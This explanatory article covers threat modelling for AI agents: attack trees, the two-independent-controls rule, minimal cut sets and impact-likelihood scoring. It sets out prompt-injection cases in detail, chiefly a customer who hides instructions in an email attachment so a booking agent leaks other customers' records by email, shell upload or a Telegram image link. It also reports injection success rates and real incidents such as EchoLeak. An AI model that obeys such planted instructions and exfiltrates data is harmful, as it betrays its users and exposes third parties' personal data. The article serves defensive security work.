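# Ranking attack scenarios against AI agents by impact and likelihood, and requiring two independent controls where the risk is highest

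## AI agents, attack paths and the two rules

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases, a browser or a command line. Someone who can influence what an agent reads can sometimes influence what it does. Even a small deployment is open to more attacks than a security team has time to study, so teams rank attack scenarios by how much harm each would do (its impact) and how likely it is to succeed (its likelihood), and start with the highest-ranked. A second rule is that every important step of a high-ranked attack should face at least two independent controls, so that no single failure lets the attacker through. Christian Schneider, a security consultant based in Cologne, published the two rules in this form in February 2026, but the ideas behind them are older and come from attack trees, risk assessment and safety engineering.

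### How text becomes action

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrid systems that join AI models to conventional software. The model reads the user's request, draws up a plan and carries it out through tools. Some tools only fetch information, for example by searching the web or opening a file. Others make changes outside the model, such as writing files, sending email or running commands. The result of each call goes back to the model, which then chooses the next step, often with no person watching. An agent that goes wrong may therefore expose the user's files to a stranger, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong gives the user bad text.

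Attackers exploit the way a language model takes in text. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several American universities, among others, the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens (word fragments). Nothing in that stream reliably marks where the user's request ends and a stranger's email begins. Databases once had a similar problem, because text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers largely solved it with queries that keep commands and data apart. Developers have tried to do the same for language models by putting markers around untrusted text, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got past them.

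In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Kim and colleagues separate direct injection, in which the attacker writes into the agent's input, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. An indirect attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to put text where the agent will retrieve it. In *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent deployment, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection to the injection of malicious code into ordinary software, because the attacker's instructions run with whatever permissions the agent already has. Current defences make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out, so the damage depends largely on what the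 agent can do.

Prompt injection has become much harder. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-written attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. The researchers then built an attacker from a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for wording that works, and it still found successful injections against the most robust models tested. They had switched off the protections around the Gemini models, and the attacker's goals were mostly harmless tool calls, so the result applies more to the models themselves than to finished products.

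An attack's chance of success also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested recent models on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. Injections with a fixed goal succeeded on the first try in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. When the attacker instead aimed for a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, the rates rose to 13.7% and 3.4% on the first try, and to 32.4% and 7.5% within three tries. When these nearby goals were outright harmful, the first-try rates were only 2.1% and 1.4%. A success rate of 1 or 2% is low for a single email, but it is more of a concern when the attacker can send a hundred.

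### A booking assistant and a malicious customer

Van hamme and colleagues work through a small deployment in which a solo developer runs an online booking platform with help from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The developer gives the agent tasks over the messaging app Telegram, such as checking the latest sign-ups or finding out why a customer sees errors. The agent also reads and answers customer support email. It can query the live database of customer records, bookings and invoices, and it can send messages. By default, it runs commands without a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach), and no person confirms its tool calls.

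A malicious customer wants the records of other customers. The customer needs little technical skill and doesn't have to break into anything, since customers are supposed to write to support. The customer sends an email with an attachment that contains hidden instructions, for example in zero-width characters. When the agent processes the email, the instructions direct it to look up customer records and send them out. The agent could upload the records to the attacker's server with a shell command, put them in an ordinary email, or write a Telegram message containing an image link with the records in the web address. Telegram fetches such images automatically, so the request for the image delivers the data without anyone clicking the link. The whole attack can happen in a single turn of the agent's work.

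The customer succeeds only if the agent accepts their instructions and the data leaves the developer's systems. Van hamme and colleagues consider the injection hard to rule out here, because the agent's job is to read customer email.

### Why each step can look legitimate

Each step of this attack is ordinary on its own. The agent opens a customer's email to support, queries a database it has permission to query, and sends a message through a channel it uses every day. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged party to act for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a procurement agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow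 can use the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions as a trusted agent's, which delays detection.

A review that checks each component separately can miss such an attack. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) describes an office assistant whose mailbox, document search, model and tool connections all pass a review with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that reviewers usually apply to one component at a time. He also cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025. A single crafted email could make the assistant fetch internal files and send their contents to an attacker, with no action by the user. Kurakin and colleagues repeat a simpler example from earlier work. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs for an administrator, but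 together they amount to ransomware.

The user may see nothing wrong either. In tests for *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the older model GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a normal part of the job and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a finished task is poor evidence that no attack took place.

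Schneider (2026), in *Application Security Insights*, recounts a real incident of roughly this kind. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that the title of a public bug report could make an AI agent at Cline, the maker of a coding assistant, run a malicious command. The attack could end with the theft of the credential Cline used to publish its software. Eight days later someone used a compromised credential to publish an altered version of the software, which stayed available for about eight hours. Public information does not establish that the intruder followed every step of the attack Khan described, though Schneider thinks it very likely.

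### The vocabulary

The harm comes from the whole chain, so a team has to describe and protect all of it. To do this, the team needs a few terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenario | A concrete account of who attacks, through which entry point, by what steps and to what harm | A customer uses support email to obtain other customers' records |
| Attack path | One sequence of steps from an entry point to the harm | Hidden instructions in an attachment, a database query, an email to the attacker |
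| Node | One step or sub-goal in an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into parts | The agent emails records to an outside address |
| Control | Anything that prevents, detects or limits a step | A list of the only addresses to which the agent may write |
| Impact | The harm if the scenario succeeds | Disclosure of personal data, with legal consequences |
| Likelihood | The chance that the scenario succeeds | High, because any customer can write to support and little stands in the way |

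A scenario usually contains several paths. The malicious customer has at least three ways to get the records out, and a control that closes one of them may leave the others open. Likelihood depends on the attacker as well as the system. Van hamme and colleagues compare the attacker's skill with the skill each step requires, then estimate the chance that the attacker gets past the existing controls.

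### The two rules

Both rules appear in a short list of practical advice near the end of Schneider's guide. Under the ranking rule, teams order their scenarios by impact and likelihood and analyse in detail those that are high on both. In his example, an attack that requires physical access to a data centre is less urgent than one that arrives by email. Under the two-control rule, each high-priority node must have "at least two independent controls that could prevent it". A node with only one control is a single point of failure, and the team has to add protection.

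In the booking example, suppose the developer allows the agent to email only recipients on a permitted list. This puts one control on the node where records leave by email, but if someone adds a wrong address to the list, the records can still go out. To satisfy the rule, the developer would need a second control on the same node, perhaps requiring a person to approve any message containing customer data.

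Counting controls across the whole system would overstate the protection against this scenario. Van hamme and colleagues recommend two controls, a recipient list for email and a filter that removes data-carrying links from the agent's Telegram messages. Both are useful, but each covers a different route by which data can leave, so each route still depends on a single control.

The word "prevent" narrows the rule further. Schneider distinguishes controls that block a node from those that only make it observable, and read literally, the rule requires two of the blocking kind. A log of every database query would help the developer find out afterwards what the customer took, but it would not stop the theft.

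Schneider's rule applies the wider principle of defence in depth, which is to give a system several layers of protection so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend defence in depth for agents to avoid single points of failure. They advise "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls" without giving a number, whereas Schneider's rule sets a minimum that a team can check node by node.

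The two rules belong to a longer method of eight steps in three phases. During discovery, the team maps the system onto five zones (inputs, planning, tool use, memory and communication between agents), lists the entry points in each, and walks through realistic attacks that start there. During formalisation, the team builds attack trees for the highest-risk scenarios. It then tags each node with a risk from the top-ten list for agents by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, and derives controls from a table that links those risks to AIUC-1, a standard against which auditors certify AI agents. During validation, the team asks what would happen if a control failed or an attacker knew about it, and checks whether any agent session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Schneider's original version had seven steps. He reorganised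 it after OWASP published the table in May 2026, but kept the wording of the two rules.

### What the rules leave open

The rules are a practitioner's advice, not a formal standard. Schneider has more than 20 years of experience in software engineering and security, and he has a commercial interest in the method. His *Consulting* page offers attack trees and threat modelling for agents, and the guide ends with an offer of security assessments. This is no reason to dismiss the advice, which agrees with much of what others recommend. The six agencies give similar advice that high-stakes actions should need a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents. But Schneider presents no measurements to show how much a second control helps, or why the minimum should be two rather than three.

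The guide also has no scale for impact or likelihood, so readers must choose their own. One team might sort its scenarios into low, medium and high while another estimates probabilities and costs, and the two could rank the same system's scenarios differently.

He also doesn't say how high a scenario must rank before its nodes count as high-priority. The ranking applies to scenarios but the two-control requirement applies to nodes, which leaves a small gap in the logic. The natural reading is that every node in a high-ranked scenario is high-priority too. For the booking assistant, this would include the node where the agent accepts the customer's hidden instructions, which is the hardest place to find even one dependable control.

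The largest question is what "independent" means, because the guide does not define it. Two controls are usually considered independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Two filters from different companies may not meet that definition, since the same cleverly worded email might get past both. In a follow-up from April 2026, *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, Schneider acknowledges that controls on agents often fail together and advises teams to test whether a backup catches what the first control misses. He adds that the acceptable level of remaining risk is a policy choice for each organisation. He does not set a standard for how much independence is enough.

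## Drawing the attack tree and finding single points of failure

The two-control rule counts controls at the nodes of an attack tree, so a team has to draw the tree before it can apply the rule. Attack trees grew out of fault trees, a safety engineering technique. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. They started with a failure they wanted to avoid and worked backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 related methods. It credits Weiss with the first such tree for computer attacks in 1991, and Salter and colleagues with the name "attack tree" in 1998.

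The best-known account of attack trees is Bruce Schneier's magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999). (He is not Christian Schneider.) In his example, the attacker's goal is to open a safe, and this goal is the root of the tree. Below it are four ways to get there: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of them is enough, so they hang from an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so those steps hang from an AND node.

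### How nodes combine

The node types determine how values pass up the tree. If every step at the bottom has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the safe's combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the attacker would switch to threats, which cost $60,000. Strengthening one branch of an OR node can therefore raise the node's cost only to that of the next-cheapest branch.

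A plain AND node doesn't specify the order of the steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines an ordered AND, which requires the attacker to complete the steps in sequence. The paper describes two ways to take over a file server. In the first, the attacker uploads a list of trusted computers, uses that trust to run commands remotely, and then exploits a memory error to become administrator, and each step works only after the previous one. In the second, the attacker exploits two flaws in the login system, in either order.

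The steps of an attack on an agent mostly have to happen in order. The agent has to read the hidden instructions before it acts on them, and it has to fetch the data before it sends the data out. From this order, a defender can tell how far an attack will have gone when a control acts. For example, a person who must approve outgoing messages steps in after the agent has read the data but before anyone outside has it.

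Some attack trees, called attack-defence trees, also include the defender's moves. Any attack node can have a countermeasure attached, and the attacker may be able to counter it. *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the theft of the Mona Lisa. The thief can enter by the door or the window. The museum can secure the door with an alarm or cameras, and the thief needs both the username and the password to disable the alarm.

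AND and OR have the opposite effect for the defender. If either the alarm or the cameras would stop the thief, the thief has to defeat both, as the two-control rule requires. If the guards respond only when the alarm rings and the cameras confirm a break-in, the thief needs to defeat just one, so the two devices count as one control under the rule. Similarly, if an agent's outgoing messages go to a human reviewer only after a filter flags them, the filter and the reviewer count as one control, because the reviewer never sees a message that the filter misses.

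### The tree for the customer records

A vague goal such as "compromise the agent" produces a vague tree, so Schneider writes each goal as a sentence with a person, an aim and a consequence. For the booking platform, it might read, "As a malicious customer, I want the support agent to send me other customers' records so that I can sell them." The person indicates where the attack starts, the aim becomes the top of the tree, and the consequence is what the team later rates as impact.

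Van hamme and colleagues then work downwards in three stages. They split the harm into objectives that must all succeed, list the techniques that could achieve each objective, and match each technique to the concrete channels in the deployment, leaving out any that the system's design makes impossible. A simplified version of their tree for the customer records looks like this:

- The customer obtains other customers' records (AND)
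  - The customer redirects the agent (OR)
    - with instructions in the text of a message to the agent
    - with instructions hidden in an attachment
  - The data leaves the developer's systems (OR)
    - in an upload by shell command
    - in an email
    - in a Telegram message with an image link, which loads by itself
    - in a Telegram message with an ordinary link, which the developer has to click

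The six steps at the bottom of the tree are two ways in and four ways out. Either way in can be combined with any way out, so there are eight attack paths. A fifth way out would add one step to the tree and two more paths. This is why people who list attacks from memory leave some out.

The attack fails without the database query, but the tree does not show the query as a separate objective. Adding it as a third branch under the top AND node would help in placing controls, because all eight paths run through it.

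### Why a review of the parts can miss the chain

A STRIDE review starts from the parts of the system instead of the attacker's goal. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s. A reviewer uses it to look for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone denying what they did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

In Schneider's office-assistant example, each part passes review for a sensible reason. Only authenticated users can reach the mailbox, and the document search filters what it takes in. Access controls protect the model and its standing instructions, and the tools come from an approved list with permission checks. Even with all these controls in place, text from a stranger's email can travel through the search into the model's plan and out again through an approved tool. According to Schneider, reviews miss this because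 STRIDE has no category for an attacker's text that influences the agent's later reasoning, and because reviewers record the steps of a single attack chain as separate threats.

A defender of STRIDE could fairly reply that this review was too generous, because the six categories don't confine a reviewer to single components. A reviewer can find a tampering threat by asking how an untrusted email might alter the agent's plan, and an information disclosure threat by asking what an outgoing message might contain. Schneider concedes much of this. He writes that an attack like EchoLeak no longer looks compliant once the reviewer applies STRIDE to the whole path, and he presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling.

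The security consultancy Bishop Fox similarly argues in *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) that "AI doesn't break STRIDE" but does break the assumption that each part of a system has a fixed role, since an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. It recommends using STRIDE together with a framework made for agents, though it considers STRIDE alone sufficient for the simplest version of a travel-booking agent. Microsoft, where STRIDE began, now warns in its guidance on AI systems that failures can compound across components and that attackers can gain privileges by chaining steps.

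A team could also combine the two methods by running STRIDE on each component and then arranging the threats it finds in a tree to see which of them connect. Adam Shostack's textbook chapter, *Attack Trees* (2014), presents trees both as an alternative to STRIDE and as a way to organise threats found by other means. Schneider's example shows that a component review can miss a chain, but not how often this happens, because he reports no trial in which teams reviewed the same agent with and without trees.

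### Minimal cut sets

Once the tree is drawn, the team can work out how few things have to go wrong before the attacker succeeds. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a cut set as a combination of basic events that can cause the failure at the top of the tree. A cut set is minimal if every event in it is needed to cause that failure. In attack trees the events are the attacker's steps, and *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) calls a set of steps a "minimal attack" if leaving out any step makes it fail.

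*How hard can it be?* (2024) works out these sets for Operation Wocao, a hacking campaign in the catalogue of the research organisation MITRE. The intruders had three minimal ways to get into a network. They could exploit either of two flaws in a piece of server software, or obtain valid credentials and connect through the company's remote-access service. The two flaws are the more urgent threats because exploiting either one takes a single step.

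To study defences, a team can treat the failure of each control as the basic event. A minimal cut set is then a smallest set of control failures that opens a path to the goal. Suppose the developer of the booking platform protects only the exits, with the recipient list for email, the link filter for Telegram and a sandbox without network access, which stops uploads by shell command. The minimal cut sets are:

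- the sandbox fails
- the recipient list fails
- the link filter fails

Any one failure lets the records out. Now suppose the developer also limits the database, so that an agent working on a support email can read only the sender's own records. The minimal cut sets become:

- the record limit and the sandbox fail
- the record limit and the recipient list fail
- the record limit and the link filter fail

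With one more control, every way out has a backup.

For the reverse analysis, NASA defines minimal path sets, the smallest sets of events that engineers must prevent to be sure that the failure will not happen. The booking example has two such sets, so the failure is prevented if either the record limit holds or all three exit controls hold. One control on a step that all paths share can therefore be enough where the branches would need several.

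### Three meanings of "single point of failure"

Writers on the subject use "single point of failure" for three different situations, and two of them occur in Schneider's guide.

Under the two-control rule, a single point of failure is a node with only one control, such as the email exit, whose only control is its recipient list. The exit remains a single point of failure after the developer adds the record limit, because that limit is on a different node.

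IEEE uses the term "single point of failure" for a minimal cut set with one member, so a single failure causes the whole harm. In an attack, this is a path with only one barrier. Each exit in the booking example had only one barrier until the developer limited the database.

Schneider gives "single point of failure" a different meaning. He says drawing trees helps teams spot places "where one control protects multiple paths". The record limit is such a control. If it fails, the three exit controls can still stop records from getting out, but all the exits lose their backup at once.

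A team that mixes up these meanings can argue at length about whether a system has a single point of failure. The booking platform with four controls has several if the team counts nodes and none if it counts paths, and it depends heavily on one shared control. Replacing "single point of failure" with "node with one control", "path with one barrier" or "shared control" helps avoid the confusion.

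Shared controls are easy to overlook in a drawing. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) points out that attack trees are strictly speaking graphs, because one part can feed into several nodes above it. Copying a shared control under every branch keeps the tree neat but makes the control look like several separate ones. The dependence is visible if the control is drawn once, with a line to each step it protects.

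### Working the numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the node and path views can differ. It assumes that every control misses 10% of attacks and that controls fail independently. Kordy and colleagues note that probability calculations on attack trees usually need an added assumption such as independence. Controls on real agents often fail together, so the results for consecutive steps are best cases.

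Suppose an attack needs three steps, each with one control that the attacker has a 10% chance of getting past. If the controls are independent, the attacker has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three. Every node breaks the two-control rule, but if one control fails, two others on the path can still stop the attack.

If an attacker can try two routes, each with one control that holds 90% of the time, the attack fails only if both controls hold. That happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the attacker gets through 19% of the time. This assumes that the defender doesn't shut the attacker out after a failed first attempt.

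The booking platform combines the two patterns. In the table below, the agent always accepts the customer's instructions unless the row includes controls on that step, and the customer can try all three kinds of exit (shell command, email and Telegram).

| Arrangement | Calculation | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps in a row, one control each | 0.1³ | 0.1% |
| Two alternative routes, one control each | 1 − 0.9² | 19% |
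| Two alternative routes, two controls each | 1 − 0.99² | 2% |
| Booking platform, one control on each exit | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |
| Booking platform, record limit added | 0.1 × 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Booking platform, two controls on every node | 0.01 × 0.01 × 2.97% | 0.0003% |

The record limit cuts successful attacks by a factor of ten. If the developer instead added a second control to each of the three exits, about 3% of attacks would succeed, so one control on the shared step works slightly better than three on the branches. With two controls on every node, only about three attacks in a million would succeed, but the developer would need ten controls instead of four.

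Shared controls change these results. Suppose one filter guards all three steps in a row, and an attack that gets past it once gets past it every time. The attacker then succeeds 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. If the same filter guards two alternative routes, the attacker also succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 19% for two separate filters, because an attack that fails on one route also fails on the other. A shared control is therefore most dangerous where a team has counted it more than once along the same path.

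### Two per node or two per path

A rule of two per path requires that no single control failure lets the attacker reach the goal, which means every minimal cut set must contain at least two failures. A rule of two per node applies the same requirement to each step separately, assuming the attacker has already completed all the others. Any path that meets the node rule therefore meets the path rule, provided the two controls on a node are separate.

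The two rules are equivalent only when a path has just one step where a control is possible. The node rule becomes stricter with each additional step. Schneider's own sample tree has four steps joined by AND: a developer installs a malicious tool server, its instructions reach the agent, the server can read the developer's credentials, and the agent can connect to the attacker's machines. One control on each step would put four barriers on the path. Under the node rule, each of the four steps would still be a single point of failure, and the path would need eight controls.

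Besides costing less, the path rule has two advantages over the node rule. First, a second good control may not exist for some nodes. The step where the booking agent accepts hidden instructions is one of these, so the developer may do better to settle for a weak defence there and put strong ones on the database and the exits. Second, the node rule depends on how finely the analyst draws the tree. If the analyst splits "the agent emails the records" into "the agent writes the email" and "the mail server sends it", the node rule requires two more controls, though the system is the same. The path rule gives the same answer for both drawings.

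The node rule, however, is easier to check. A reviewer can look at one node at a time, whereas the path rule requires examining every path, and the number of paths grows quickly as channels are added. The node rule also protects better against what the team did not foresee. Controls early in a path do not stop an attacker who enters it later. They can also fail to prevent damage when there is no attacker. Van hamme and colleagues describe a developer who asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Only controls on the database step could have prevented this, because there were no malicious instructions to filter.

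Two controls per path is a sensible minimum for any serious scenario, since a path with one barrier is weak by any of these definitions. Two per node is worth the extra effort on steps that many paths share and on steps that can cause harm without the earlier steps, such as writing to a database or sending data outside. Requiring two at every node of a long path adds many controls that mainly guard against gaps in the tree.

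### What a tree leaves out

Those gaps are the main weakness of the method. Schneier admits that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack, and he advises the person who drew the tree to pass it to someone else for additions and to repeat this, possibly over several months. NASA similarly warns that fault trees cover only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Van hamme and colleagues say the completeness of their trees is "bounded by an analyst's knowledge" and by the threat catalogues the analyst consults. They add that when a new technique appears, the layout of the tree makes it easy to find the scenarios it affects. This makes the tree easier to maintain, but someone still has to notice the new technique. Any attack path missing from the tree will also be missing from the cut sets.

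Attack trees also show little of the underlying system. In *AADT*, Messe and Shaked criticise current attack-defence trees for concentrating on threats and leaving out the parts of the system that an attack compromises. For example, the booking agent's shell commands run inside the sandbox but its email tool runs outside, so the sandbox blocks one exit but not the other. The two exits appear side by side on the tree, and only a diagram of the system reveals the difference. Similarly, two controls on separate branches may run on the same server without the tree showing it.

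A tree is also useful only if people can read and change it. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiment on this question. After watching a training video, 25 participants answered about 77% of the test questions correctly. They did well at reading trees of familiar attacks, such as a burglary (91%), but much worse at adding to or modifying a tree (61%), where their score was not significantly above the researchers' pass mark of 60%.

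The journal version by Broccia and colleagues adds a second experiment, with 49 people in a classroom. The reading score was almost the same, at 92%, and the score for modifying trees rose to 75%. The second group worked on paper instead of in an online editor, which may account for some of the improvement.

Schneider cites this research as evidence that practitioners accept attack-defence trees, but the participants were students and academics, about 80% of whom had no earlier training in the notation. Broccia and colleagues call for case studies in real security work. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, tested 102 people, 49 of them with little background in computer science, and concluded that very limited technical knowledge is enough for people to accept the notation. This is encouraging for workshops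 that include managers or lawyers. But the experiments measured how well people handle trees that researchers gave them and whether they like the notation. A security team has to build its own tree from scratch, which is harder than the modifying tasks on which participants scored lowest. None of the experiments tested whether teams with trees find more single points of failure than teams without them.

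## Scoring impact and likelihood

An attack tree shows how an attacker could reach a goal. A team with a dozen trees decides which to work on first by scoring each scenario for impact and likelihood, then combining the two scores. Schneider's guide has readers choose their own scales. Van hamme and colleagues provide scales in MATRA, which adapts a 2012 risk assessment guide from the US standards institute NIST, and use them to score three scenarios for the booking platform.

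### Rating the impact

MATRA starts with what the business could lose. The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists the assets in it. The booking platform has seven: the keys to outside services, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent itself, the production database and the customers. Customers are on the list because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controlled the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords.

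For each asset, the people who run the business estimate what it would cost them if someone read it without permission (a loss of confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). They choose from three grades:

- **Low:** disruption and losses are limited, and recovery is quick.
- **Moderate:** losses are noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- **High:** operations suffer major disruption or the losses are significant, and recovery is slow or perhaps impossible.

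The grade can depend on who causes the harm. On the booking platform, a leak of the service keys is High if an attacker causes it and Low if it happens by accident. Corrupted database records are High if an attacker causes them and Moderate if it happens by accident. An outage gets a single grade because it does the same damage whoever causes it.

The team then writes the impact scenarios, each with an asset, a kind of harm and a concrete loss, and gives each one the highest grade that any source of harm received. Eight of the booking platform's nine scenarios are High. The exception is an attack that plants false information in the agent's memory. The ranking in this deployment therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood. The same will probably be true for other agents with broad access, since most of what they can reach matters to someone.

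### Rating the likelihood

Before rating likelihood, the team drops any attacker who has no motive or no way in. Van hamme and colleagues keep four sources of harm for the booking platform: a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider whose capability falls between those two, and accidents.

Each step at the bottom of the attack tree then gets two ratings. The first, capability fit, compares the attacker's skill with the skill the step requires. It is High if the attacker is skilled enough, Moderate if the attacker falls one level short, and Low if the gap is two levels. The second is the chance that the step succeeds against existing controls. It is High if there are no controls, and an effective control lowers it.

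A lookup table combines the two ratings into one likelihood for the step. If the ratings match, the result is that rating. If only one is Moderate, the result is the other rating. High and Low together give Moderate.

The team then combines the likelihoods, working up the tree. Where the attacker has several routes to the same objective, the team takes the highest likelihood, since an attacker will prefer the easiest route. Where several objectives must all succeed, the team takes the lowest, since the hardest objective limits the attack. These rules replace multiplying probabilities, which is impossible with grades. They are easy to apply, but they ignore the number of routes and objectives. Five easy routes score the same as one, and an attack with three Moderate objectives scores the same as an attack with one.

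Finally, the team looks up the scenario's risk in a matrix. The number in each cell is the impact grade multiplied by the likelihood grade, with each grade counted from 1 to 3.

| | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| **Moderate likelihood** | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| **Low likelihood** | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

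### The customer records: 9, 9, then 3

To steal the customer records, the customer has to redirect the agent and get the data out. Impact is High because of the legal consequences. Van hamme and colleagues first score the default setup, then add a sandbox with no network access, and finally add the recipient list for email and the link filter for Telegram. The upper part of this table gives the chance that each way of getting the data out succeeds against the controls in place.

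| | Default | With sandbox | With sandbox, recipient list and link filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload by shell command | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Telegram image link | High | High | Low |
| Telegram ordinary link | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Easiest way out** | High | High | Low |
| **Redirecting the agent** | High | High | High |
| **Likelihood of the scenario** | High | High | Low |
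| **Risk** | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The sandbox works as intended, but the score stays at 9 because email and image links bypass it. Adding only the recipient list would also leave the score at 9, because the image link would still be rated High. If the developer then filtered images but forgot ordinary links, the score would be 6, because ordinary links work only when someone clicks them. The score would fall to 3 only if the developer dealt with every way out.

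The score reflects only the easiest route, so a developer who looked at nothing else might conclude that the sandbox was useless. MATRA therefore includes a second view, the full attack surface, which covers every feasible route. In this view the sandbox is a clear improvement because it cuts the number of High-rated ways out from three to two. The second view has no formula, so the team has to use its own judgment to assess it.

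Redirecting the agent remains High throughout, so the whole reduction comes from limiting what the agent can do afterwards.

The drop to 3 also depends on how much skill each way out is judged to require. In the lookup table, an effective control lowers a step to Low only if the step requires more skill than the attacker has, so for this low-skilled customer each way out must require at least moderate skill. If the developer decided that asking an agent to send an email takes hardly any skill, the capability fit would be High and the controls could lower the ways out only to Moderate. The scenario would then score 6, making it a high risk instead of a moderate one.

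The record limit, which lets the agent read only the sender's own records, would lower the score on its own. Suppose the developer adds the database query to the tree as a third required objective and rates it Low once the limit is in place. The lowest of the three ratings is then Low, so the scenario's score falls from 9 to 3. If the developer adds the three exit controls too, the score is still 3, because the method doesn't lower it further for a second good barrier on the same path.

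### A wrong update with no attacker

The team scores accidents with the same arithmetic, but because there is no attacker, it replaces capability fit with an estimate of how often the event happens by itself. A lack of controls can't raise the likelihood above this estimate.

In the accidental case, the agent cancels paid bookings along with the old unpaid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong. For this to happen, the agent must write a faulty command, and the command must change real data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the first as Moderate and the second as High, because the agent can write to the database without restriction. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, which combined with High impact gives a risk of 6.

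If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, faulty commands can no longer change anything. The second objective falls to Low and the risk falls to 3. But the agent also can't cancel bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. The developer could instead require a person to confirm each change before it runs. The agent could then still cancel bookings, but this control depends on that person noticing when a database command is missing a condition.

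The impact grade is open to question. The business rated accidental corruption of the database Moderate and deliberate corruption High. The scenario takes the higher grade because MATRA's rule is to use the worst source of harm. With a Moderate grade, the risk would be 4 before the fix and 2 after it, and the scenario might fall below the level at which a team acts.

Van hamme and colleagues also score an outage. A competitor plants instructions in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research, and the agent runs a query so large that it ties up the database for every customer. The risk falls from the default of 9 to 3 when the developer limits the running time, estimated cost and number of queries. The sandbox doesn't help with the outage or the wrong update, because the agent has to reach the database to do its job. All three scenarios involve the same database, but each needs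 a different control.

### Schemes with more levels

MAESTRO, a framework from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers for threat modelling. Its *Risk Scoring Methodology* rates impact and likelihood on four levels each and attaches a deadline to the result. In its matrix, 9 of the 16 cells are High or Critical, while only 3 of the 9 cells in MATRA's matrix are in the top two levels.

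| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very likely** | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| **Likely** | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Unlikely** | Low | Low | Medium | High |

A Critical risk blocks deployment or production use until the team has dealt with it, which it must do by the next release or within 24 hours. The team has one or two sprints (short development cycles) to deal with a High risk and the current quarter for a Medium one. Low risks wait for the next scheduled review. Within each level, risks that attackers can reach over a network come before those that need physical access, and reliable attacks come before those that depend on timing or luck. The guide also multiplies each risk by the share of its mitigation that is still missing, which can reduce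 a Critical risk's calculated score to zero.

The likelihood levels are the most useful part for a team that counts controls. An attack is Unlikely if it requires a sophisticated attacker and several controls to fail at once, and Possible if moderate skill or a single control failure is enough. A second control can therefore lower the likelihood rating, which it can't do under MATRA's arithmetic. For a harm of Critical severity, lowering the likelihood from Possible to Unlikely reduces the risk from Critical to High.

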